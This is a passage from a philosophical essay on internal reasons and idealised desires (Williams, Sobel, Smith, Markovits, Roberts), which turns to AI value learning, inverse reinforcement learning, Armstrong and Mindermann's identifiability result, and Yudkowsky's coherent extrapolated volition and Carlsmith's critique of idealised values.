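As in the petrol case, we can't use O'Neill's distinction to decide whether to accept the third premise. Enoch's challenge applies to the same premise. But Martin's attitude gives it some support. If a friend told him that Peter had never said it, Martin might insist that Peter had, but he would be unlikely to reply that it made no difference.

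"Martin would make peace if he were loyal" doesn't ascribe anything false to him either. But it fails Sobel's test, since a loyal man can't be indifferent to his brother. O'Neill's distinction helps us notice when a theorist misdescribes Martin, but we need something like Sobel's test to notice when a theorist describes him correctly and then judges him by values he doesn't have.

### How much persuasion counts as reasoning?

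Suppose Martin's mother shows the apparently indifferent Martin a photograph of Peter at seven, waiting for him at the school gate in the rain. Martin had forgotten this. To his surprise, he would now like to see his brother. He may have reasoned his way to this desire with some help, or his mother may have influenced his feelings.

Williams wrote in *Internal and external reasons* that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". This didn't worry him, because he thought only defenders of external reasons needed a precise boundary, since they accuse people of irrationality. But if reasoning and conversion lie on one continuum, McDowell can ask why a reason that someone recognises through conversion should be wholly different in kind from one they recognise through reasoning.

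Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, interprets Williams's appeal to imagination more exactly, as a requirement of coherence. If someone is disposed to take pleasure in imagining a thing for its own sake, he should also be disposed to bring it about when he thinks he can. On this reading, the photograph helped Martin to reason if it brought out a fondness he already had, in which case he was less indifferent than he seemed. He didn't reason his way to the fondness if the photograph created it. The distinction is clear, but his mother could hardly tell which had happened, and perhaps Martin couldn't either.

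The accuracy of the mother's photograph of Martin and Peter at the school gate doesn't settle whether she has improved only Martin's reasoning. The cousin may have an equally accurate photograph of Peter smashing Martin's bicycle. Nobody can vividly imagine everything, so someone has to choose what to dwell on, and choosing the school gate seems to assume that a shared childhood matters. Williams could reply that Martin's own concerns determine what is relevant. This works if the photograph bears on something Martin already cares about. If he has almost no such concern, what he ends up wanting may depend mostly on who talks to him first, and then it is hard to say that his mother has changed only how well he reasons.

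Sound reasoning can also lead the same person in opposite directions. Roberts (2001), in *Self-Respecting Practical Reason*, discusses Cordelia, whose father, King Lear, asks his daughters to compete in praising him. Cordelia could reason from her love for him that she should humour his vanity, or from her love of honesty that she should refuse. Roberts objects that if both lines of reasoning are sound, Williams can't explain why one is better, except by pointing to her stronger motive.

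Williams claimed only that a sound deliberative route shows that someone has a reason to do something, not that she has *most* reason to do it. Cordelia can have a reason to flatter Lear and a reason to refuse, and part of deliberating is considering which of her concerns matters more to her. Anyone who thinks she should put honesty first, whatever she decides, is no longer relying on her reasoning.

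### What reason includes

In 1986, Korsgaard objected that Williams's conclusion depends on a narrow view of reason. Her objection relies on a distinction between two kinds of scepticism. Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that content scepticism is the view that reason can't by itself guide our choices. In Hume's version, our desires set our ends and reason only finds the means. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason by itself can move anyone to act.

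Williams seems to start from motivation, since the Martin without loyalty has no motive that would lead him to make peace. But Finlay reports Korsgaard's view that this sort of doubt about motivation presupposes doubt about content, because we can't say where Martin's reasoning would lead until we know what counts as reasoning.

Suppose Kant is right that reasoning about what to do includes checking whether one could will that everyone act in the same way. Martin is about to condemn Peter on a cousin's word, and he might find that he can't will this for everyone, himself included. If every reasoner can respond to this check, then even this Martin can conclude that he should hear Peter out. Williams conceded to Korsgaard that a reason of this kind would be internal.

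But Korsgaard's point doesn't show that reason includes Kant's check. To show that, one must explain why a person who ignores the check is reasoning badly and not just being unfair. Michael Smith and Julia Markovits have both tried to do something like this.

### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith started from conditions much like Williams's: a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. As Sobel explains, Smith added that this person isn't depressed or apathetic, and cares whether his desires as a whole are coherent and justified. Smith claimed that everyone who met these conditions would converge on the same desires, and that there could be no reasons for action unless they did.

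If he was right about convergence, full rationality would give the Martin without loyalty the same desires as everyone else, and nobody would have to require him to be loyal.

Tastes are an obvious problem, because one rational person may like beer and another wine. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of the circumstances. The beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason for him to go there. Sobel admires this reply but thinks it covers only tastes, which he contrasts with ideals using Allan Gibbard's examples. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be cruel.

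Smith's claim requires all rational people to agree on which preferences are tastes, and then on every ideal, including personal ones such as always dressing well. Loyalty to a brother might be a taste or an ideal. Some people would want to stand by a brother even if they stopped caring about him, while others think family feeling is nice for those who have it.

Smith's convergence requires everyone to want to stand by *their own* brother, not just to want Peter to have a loyal brother. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (Howard 2024) examines an apparent tension between Smith's convergence and personal reasons like this, such as those between parent and child.

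Smith thought that without convergence our reasons would depend on which desires we happen to have, and that this would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this way but is still a good reason to choose it. It would also be very odd if anyone's having a reason to avoid pain depended on all rational beings agreeing about everything else.

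Smith's evidence that people would converge is that moral argument often produces agreement. But Sobel notes that much of this agreement came from force, religious authority, or a moral vocabulary that people already shared. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. Even those cases would be evidence only about human beings, while his claim covers every possible rational agent.

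Smith now calls this part of his book a failure. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist. Each has considered and rejected the other's premises, and has made his own beliefs and desires as coherent as he can. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two isn't ideal. Smith can't find out which in the natural way, by asking whose premises lead to the truth about value, because he was trying to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there is such a truth.

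Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, and they can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. The best agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do, but other people can get in the way, and so can an agent's own later self. Smith concludes that an ideal agent wants everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He once claimed that ideal agents would agree on much more than these two desires, but he thinks the two give all agents reasons, whatever they want.

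This correction looks substantive by Sobel's test, because nobody could satisfy it without caring about other people's ability to act. Smith can reply that he derived the two desires from the idea of an agent, without first assuming that they were worth having. But it isn't clear why, on this derivation, Martin needs to show restraint. He does better as an agent if other people don't interfere with him, but this depends on their restraint rather than his. Smith stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but Martin doesn't live among ideal agents. Smith also leaves to another occasion the argument that his stipulation is part of the best way to conceive of an ideal agent.

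### From consistency to morality

Markovits tries to derive morality from consistency, in *Moral Reason* (2014). For her, a procedural requirement to have some end comes from how that end relates to the person's other ends, and in particular from the demand that they be consistent and coherent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, sets out her argument. Applied to Martin, it goes roughly like this:

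1. If Martin still values something after reasoning well, he has a reason to pursue it.
2. He has to explain why his valuing things gives him reasons.
3. It isn't an adequate explanation that what each person values gives reasons to that person alone.
4. The only coherent explanation is that what he values matters because *he* matters. But Peter matters in the same way, so what Peter values gives Martin reasons too.

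If this works, the Martin without loyalty contradicts himself when he ignores Peter's feelings. Nobody has to assume at the start that he should care about Peter, because caring about anything at all commits him to it.

Sobel objects to the third step because "incoherent" can mean either contradictory or merely untidy. If Martin values fishing, jazz and revenge and has no idea what connects them, his values are untidy but not necessarily contradictory. He can also tidy them up by adopting the general principle that whatever people value after reasoning well gives them reasons. That principle applies to Peter as much as to Martin.

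Markovits suspects that we can recognise a parent's reason to help her own child only if we think that parents helping their children is valuable from everyone's point of view. Sobel replies that a suspicion isn't enough to show that anyone is inconsistent. If Martin's love of fishing gives him a reason to fish, then anyone who loved it as he does, in a similar position, would have a reason to fish. A subjectivist accepts that, but it doesn't follow that Peter has a reason to help Martin fish.

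She also argues that a man who cared only about stamps would lack humility, because he would dismiss what almost everyone else finds valuable. Sobel agrees if the man thinks that stamps matter for everyone and that other people's passions don't matter at all. But he may think that other people's passions give them reasons just as stamps give him his.

This reply seems right, though it shows only that someone can be selfish without being inconsistent. Sobel claims that a person can reject the idea that people matter without making a mistake in reasoning, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the idea.

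### Ruth

Ruth cooks, cleans and drives for three grown-up children who never thank her. She knows how they treat her, and her desires fit together, because she wants the children to be comfortable and wants very little for herself. When a friend suggests a holiday, she says it would be a waste of money just for her.

Roberts argues against Williams with the example of people who lack self-respect. Such people can know the facts and deliberate soundly, yet still have reasons to live differently that they can't reach from their own motives. On Roberts's view, they fail to respond to their own worth. Self-respect requires a person's motivational set to include certain concerns, so she can be wrong about what her interests are as well as about how to satisfy them. This requirement is a substantive correction to her motives, since no one could meet it and be content to count for nothing.

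Williams would look for something Ruth has missed. She may wrongly believe her children couldn't manage without her, or she may never have pictured a week by the sea. Something like this is probably true of most people in her position, and if it is true of Ruth, she has an internal reason to change. Sobel thinks a person's reasons also depend on what she will care about later, because people last through time. If Ruth will bitterly regret these years when she is seventy, that regret already gives her a reason to change.

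But suppose Ruth has missed nothing and will never regret it. She simply thinks she matters less than other people. To correct this as a false belief, as we corrected Martin's, we would have to claim that she matters as much as they do, which is a claim about value. If giving someone the facts includes correcting mistakes about value, then it isn't neutral about what is worth wanting. To keep the correction procedural, we have to limit it to facts that aren't about value, and Ruth already has those.

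Markovits might say that Ruth is inconsistent. Ruth assumes that her wish for her children to be comfortable gives her a reason to cook, and on Markovits's argument this makes sense only if Ruth herself matters. But Sobel's reply works here too. Ruth can think that what she values gives her reasons while valuing only her children's comfort.

So Williams and Sobel have to say that this Ruth has no reason to live differently. This is harder to accept than Williams's verdict on the cruel husband. We want Ruth to change for her own sake, whereas we want the husband to change for his wife's sake, and we can at least understand how her misery might give him no reason to change if he doesn't care about her. Starting from people's own motives was attractive partly because it seemed to take them seriously, but in Ruth's case it means deferring to her opinion that she doesn't deserve this.

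Roberts avoids this result, but she has to distinguish Ruth from a nun or the mother of a very sick child, who may give up just as much and still respect themselves. She bases her account of self-respect on an Aristotelian view of a good human life. If Ruth doesn't share that view, she may agree that Roberts has described a better life than hers and still not see why she should want it.

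## Extrapolating human values for AI systems

Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that learns what she wants from what she does. She cooks for her grown-up children every evening and turns down holidays, so the assistant orders the groceries and never suggests going away. If its designers think it should do more for her than that, they have to decide how it should correct what it infers from her behaviour, even if philosophers still disagree about how.

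Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people value, so that nobody has to write down a complete list of goals. Value extrapolation goes further by working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and using the answer to guide the system.

Much value learning relies on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. The inverse method uses someone's behaviour to infer the reward function she seems to be following. Companies that train language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

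### Seven evenings in ten

Nadia eats cake on seven evenings in ten and fruit on the other three. To infer her values from this, a researcher has to assume something about how values lead to choices. A common assumption is the logit model, on which a person usually chooses what she values more, and makes fewer exceptions the bigger the difference in value. If P is the probability of a choice and V is its value to Nadia, then:

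ln(P(cake) / P(fruit)) = V(cake) − V(fruit)

The left-hand side, the log-odds, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So Nadia values cake more than fruit by about 0.85, on a scale whose unit depends on how erratic her choices are.

Now suppose that temptation adds 2 to the pull of the cake without making Nadia value it more. The difference in value is then 0.85 − 2 = −1.15, so she prefers fruit. Without the temptation, she would eat cake on only about 24 per cent of evenings. An assistant will keep the cupboard full of cake if it assumes no temptation, but will hide the cake if it assumes a temptation of 2.

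Nothing about Nadia's evenings shows that the temptation is 2. If it were 0.85, she would value cake and fruit equally. Watching her for another year would give a better estimate of how often she eats cake, but the size of the temptation would still be a guess. That guess determines which of her inclinations the assistant corrects.

Her beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose that eating cake will later reduce her health by 2 units. She may enjoy cake only 0.85 more than fruit and think it harmless, or she may enjoy it 2.85 more and know exactly how much it will harm her. Either way, she eats cake on seven evenings in ten. Telling her the truth would make her mostly switch to fruit in the first case but change nothing in the second. Even Williams's modest correction of factual errors therefore requires information that her choices don't provide.

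*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same equation and states the general problem that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future, unless researchers restrict some of these beforehand. If they know what someone wants, they can infer what she believes from her choices. For example, they can assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, but they can't assume anything so simple about what Nadia wants when it comes to dessert.

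### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour π is then p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

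Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. If a system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest possible.

When theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that some absurd theories are very simple by this measure. In Nadia's case, one such theory is that she wants nothing and just does what she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment, and a third is that she always does what she wants least. A believable theory needs a longer program because it must include details such as how much harder she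 finds it to resist cake after a bad day.

We could also reverse both halves of the believable theory, so that Nadia hates everything we thought she loved and reliably aims at what she hates. The reversed theory predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple as the original.

A theory's simplicity depends on the programming language used to express it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds only for languages they consider reasonable. They also give only informal arguments that the believable theory is complicated. But these gaps don't affect the main conclusion much, because few people would want an assistant to choose among theories of their values by program length.

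They conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can derive these from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't infer what ought to be from what is. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share them.

If we ask Nadia whether eating the cake is a mistake, her answer may be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgements about their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Asking can still help, since Nadia may say every time that she wishes she ate less cake. But deciding that her answers count for more than what she does in the evenings is also a normative assumption.

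Williams's theory provides one such assumption. He would discount Nadia's temptation if it rested on a false belief, or if she would lose it by reasoning from her own concerns while properly imagining the consequences. Otherwise, he would have no grounds for subtracting 2.

### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists have a similar problem. They have much evidence that people choose inconsistently, for example by taking whatever food the cafeteria displays first. Some still want to advise governments on how to give people what they prefer, so they try to remove the effects of error from people's choices and treat what is left as what people truly prefer.

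Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016) that this practice treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists had given no good psychological reason to believe that this agent exists. Someone with perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning might still want cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. He wouldn't be making a mistake, because logic doesn't require his desires to be unaffected by how the food is arranged.

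If they are right, Nadia may have no settled preference for the figure of −1.15 to measure, which would be a worse problem than uncertainty about the size of her temptation. An economist whose argument relied on such a preference would then be idealising in O'Neill's sense, because he would be ascribing to Nadia a consistency she doesn't have.

### Labels, learners and spoiled dinners

Researchers have tried several ways round these results. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict goals directly from behaviour, using examples in which the goal is already known, so they need no theory of human error. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no method could do better on average. In simulated robot-arm tasks, their system inferred the goal even from very bad demonstrations, about as accurately as the demonstrations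 allowed.

The method works only if people behave the same way when it is used as they did in the training data. It also needs correct answers to learn from. These are easy to get for a robot arm, because the experimenter decides where the arm should go. For Nadia, someone would have to compile records of what many people ate and what they *really* wanted for dessert, and would have to make the normative assumption to do so.

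Schwarzer and colleagues also summarise evidence that it is risky to simply assume a model of human error. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. For instance, the logit model is guaranteed to identify the best action only if people take their best action more often than any other, which is in dispute in Nadia's case. Hong and colleagues found in 2023 that even tiny errors in the model can cause enormous errors in the inferred values when actions can vary continuously.

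People are also still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who makes mistakes at first but does about as well in the long run as if she had known the best action from the start. In general, her behaviour shows only what she likes best in each situation. If Nadia tries cake, fruit and cheese and settles on cheese, we can't tell whether to buy her cake or fruit when the cheese runs out. Researchers can infer more by assuming the logit model, but a learner who fitted it perfectly would already have to know the value of every option.

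Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system can tell that a user is biased. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among options that turn out well or badly, and the system sees only his choices. Suppose a man's favourite restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but he remembers half of its bad meals as good. It then seems to him that the food is good 75 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). A man with an accurate memory would behave in the same way if the restaurant really were that good and the others were correspondingly better. Biechy and colleagues prove that a system that only watches can do no better than guess which of these men it is dealing with.

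Biechy and colleagues get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, where people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. To test for it, the system can arrange a run of bad meals. A man without the bias will eventually go elsewhere, while a man with it will probably keep coming back if he was confident enough at the start. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on confidence, such as the bad memory. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

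This test relies on knowing what the man wants, and it would annoy him because the assistant has to spoil his dinner. In the model he cares only about good meals. A real customer might keep coming back because the owner is an old friend, and he would look just as biased. Intervening can show how he responds to bad meals, but someone still has to decide whether his loyalty is a value or an error.

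Researchers can also try to change people to fit a preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that trained people to state preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. Even then, one of the tested models often failed to recover a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour, though adding artificial comparisons helped. The approach makes sense when the experimenters have set the task and know the correct scores. But training Nadia to answer questions about cake in the way the algorithm assumes might create the preference that the researchers hoped to measure.

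### Fred and the diamond

The best-known proposal for value extrapolation, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is much older than these studies. Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI systems far more intelligent than any human, and he asked what goal to give such a system. He didn't want programmers to impose their own moral principles on everybody else, so he looked for a way to refer the question back to humanity.

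He imagined that his system might have a complete readout of a person's brain, which would be much better evidence than behaviour alone. The readout might show, for instance, that Nadia's temptation and her wish to be healthy have different causes, but the system still couldn't determine from it which one to act on.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. He thinks the diamond is in box A, but it is really in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, since he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knew the diamond was in box B and handed him box A wouldn't be helping him. Fred is in much the same position as the man with the petrol, and a correction this small is hard to object to.

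Yudkowsky proposed a list of further conditions for humanity as a whole, which he admitted was poetic. The system should work out what we would wish if we "knew more", as Fred would if he looked in the boxes, and if we "thought faster", which Yudkowsky took to include thinking better. His example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Both conditions are procedural by Sobel's test.

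The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose that Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but gives the excuse that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to become someone who doesn't hate anybody. So Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and concludes that Fred would be horrified by his plan.

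This condition also seems procedural, because the standard comes from Fred. But for the same reason, it can't guarantee that anyone will become kinder. A man who wished he were more ruthless would presumably become more ruthless. It also does nothing for Ruth, who doesn't wish to think more highly of herself. Williams could reach the verdict on Fred with a smaller change. If Fred realised that hatred was his real motive, he could conclude from his own belief about hatred that he should leave Steve alone, even if he still hated him as much as ever.

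Yudkowsky added the condition that we had "grown up farther together", because people don't form their values alone. He wanted to include the social influences that make people nicer, and suggested that the extrapolated people might decide to leave out others, such as trashy television. The selection may also be procedural if they make it themselves, but it is a substantive correction if a programmer chooses influences because they make people nicer.

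Under the other conditions, the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes are predictable and agree with one another, though a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. People's wishes should also determine how the extrapolation works, so that Fred has a say in which of his desires count.

### How far is too far?

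Yudkowsky recognises that an extrapolation could go too far. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would readily agree about the diamond, so the distance is short, but persuading him about Steve would take a lot of argument. At a long distance, Fred would find the result incomprehensible rather than annoying or shocking.

The further the extrapolation goes, the less the system should rely on it, especially for positive instructions. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

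Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. This limit is close to the one on Williams's adviser, who has to reason from the other person's motives. But Yudkowsky didn't think it should apply to a superintelligent system. In his view, a genie that warned Fred his wish was fatal and then granted it on request would not be helping him.

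He meant the proposal as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace entirely, and he warned that he might scrap it in 2005. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the online reference site Arbital, he recommends giving a first advanced AI some limited task instead. He also admits that terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden", so even the procedural conditions may involve judgements about what is worth wanting.

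Even after extrapolation, people may not agree on much. Arbital recommends leaving matters such as pizza toppings alone. But if the procedure found no agreement even on preferring not to die, the programmers should conclude they had defined it badly. This is a sensible rule for engineers, though it means testing the procedure against an answer they already trust.

Arbital also considers the case where 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would happily keep artificial people as slaves. It suggests that the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto the result. The system would then try again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power. The justification is that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others do it to them. That may be a good answer to them, but the filter makes the correction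 substantive, since nobody indifferent to other people could pass it.

The method of combining wishes can also go badly wrong. In one proposal, people's representatives bargain with each other, and if they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with an objection. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good, and everyone else would choose heaven. For the majority, the expected value of the lottery is (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky also wrote in the note that trying to build coherent extrapolated volition "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans", meaning people of ordinary intelligence.

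### Sobel's objections and the parliament

Combining everyone's extrapolated wishes may first require extrapolating each person's. In "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson called the result "personal CEV" and noted that it closely resembles the improved self who gives advice in ideal advisor theories. They examined which of Sobel's 1994 objections to those theories carry over to personal CEV.

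One objection to relying on the advice of a person's improved self is that the advice may depend on when in her life the improvement starts, and favouring one date seems arbitrary. The other objections are that an improved self who had lived every possible life might be unable to judge between them, or might go mad, and that she might think the actual person better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest using many improved selves at once. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and imagine a parliament of versions of the same person, extrapolated from different dates and along different paths. The members vote and make deals, so conflicting advice can be combined without anyone having to live through every life and forget it. They admit that this doesn't clearly answer the worry about being better off dead. No member could compare all the lives, and if most paths lead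 to madness, the mad members might outvote the others. The simulated members might also be people we owe something to.

In reply to the worry about death, Yudkowsky argued that people tend to feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser accustomed to perfection might see ordinary life as an enormous loss. If the extrapolation valued outcomes directly, rather than by comparison with what the adviser was used to, the adviser would see small improvements in the person's life as good. Yudkowsky also doubted that one must live a life to judge it properly. A version of him addicted to heroin would think taking heroin was a very good idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any.

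Muehlhauser and Williamson's more general defence is that Sobel attacked definitions of a person's good, whereas personal CEV is only a way for a machine to estimate it. A definition has to be right in every case, but a rough estimate may be good enough. Whether this defence works depends on what determines a person's good. If her good is independent of what her improved selves want, those selves may be useful guides to it, and improving them makes sense for the same reason as changing the battery in Enoch's watch. If their wishes determine her good, Sobel's objections return. The Arbital article takes the second view, at least about morality, since it presents extrapolated volition as an account of what "right" means.

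### Which improved self?

Yudkowsky's remark about heroin assumes that we can distinguish experiences that teach us something from those that corrupt us. Joe Carlsmith argued in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) that this is very hard if nothing is valuable independently of what people want.

He starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written into its program. We could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, and check at each stage that it still had this goal. But we wouldn't need to improve Clippy to find out what it values, because we could read the program. Human values are messier, and the improvement is supposed to make them consistent, but we have no code to check whether it has kept the person's values the same.

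Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can explain only that the patterns are a bit like happiness, although probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. The enhanced version may have seen something wonderful that he can't, or its values may have become alien to him. Carlsmith knows he would agree with it if he went through the same process, but he would like to know whether to trust the process.

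A less exotic case is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without using false statements or bad arguments. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too has to decide whether his improved self should have read it. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes.

Carlsmith finds requiring full information the most attractive way to choose the right improvement without consulting anyone's attitudes, but he doubts that it is enough. A person's final values might depend on the order in which she learned things. She would still have to resolve conflicts between her desires, and if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from ordinary facts, it isn't clear why having all the facts would let her.

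Another option is to use the improvement that the actual person favours, as Yudkowsky does when he asks who we wish we were. But people can be torn about which improvement they favour. Carlsmith also asks why a desire about one's desires should take priority over the others. If Fred hates Steve and wishes he didn't, that wish is just one more desire. And if Fred's present opinion settles which improvement is best, he can't be wrong about it, though people often change their minds about how they should change.

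Consulting the improved person instead is circular, since we first need to know which improved person to ask. Requiring that she approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help much either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and checking each other's reasoning, but wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

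Our choice of improvement would matter less if every improvement led to the same values, and Carlsmith allows that they might. Even partial agreement would be useful. He is confident that hardly any of his plausible improved selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can rule that out without deciding which of them to follow. One could argue that he has nothing to lose by deferring to them, because if they agree, he learns something important, and if they don't, no answer was better than any other. But as one reader of the essay objected, someone who already has firm convictions does have something to lose, because he may give up what he cares about for a fairly arbitrary process.

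Carlsmith concludes that his improved selves are only possible advisers, and that he has to choose which to listen to. A friend of his was upset to think that his own improved self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every method of improvement led to it. What we would want under other conditions is a fact about us, and we still have to decide how to respond to it.

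This gives the actual person more authority than Rosati did, since she required the person to be in an ordinary good state of mind. The man with the petrol is still mistaken about how to get what he wants. But Carlsmith accepts that some choices about what to value create a standard, so there is no earlier standard they could fail to meet. That will disappoint anyone who hoped improved selves could show people they were wrong about what matters.

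It suggests that an AI system should show people where different kinds of reflection might lead and leave the choice to them. Ruth's assistant could describe a Ruth who goes to the seaside and a Ruth who stays at home and cooks. But the assistant can influence her through what it describes and in what order. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system is manipulating someone when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own values. We would need to know Ruth's values to apply that test, and if Carlsmith is right, she may not have settled them until she chooses.
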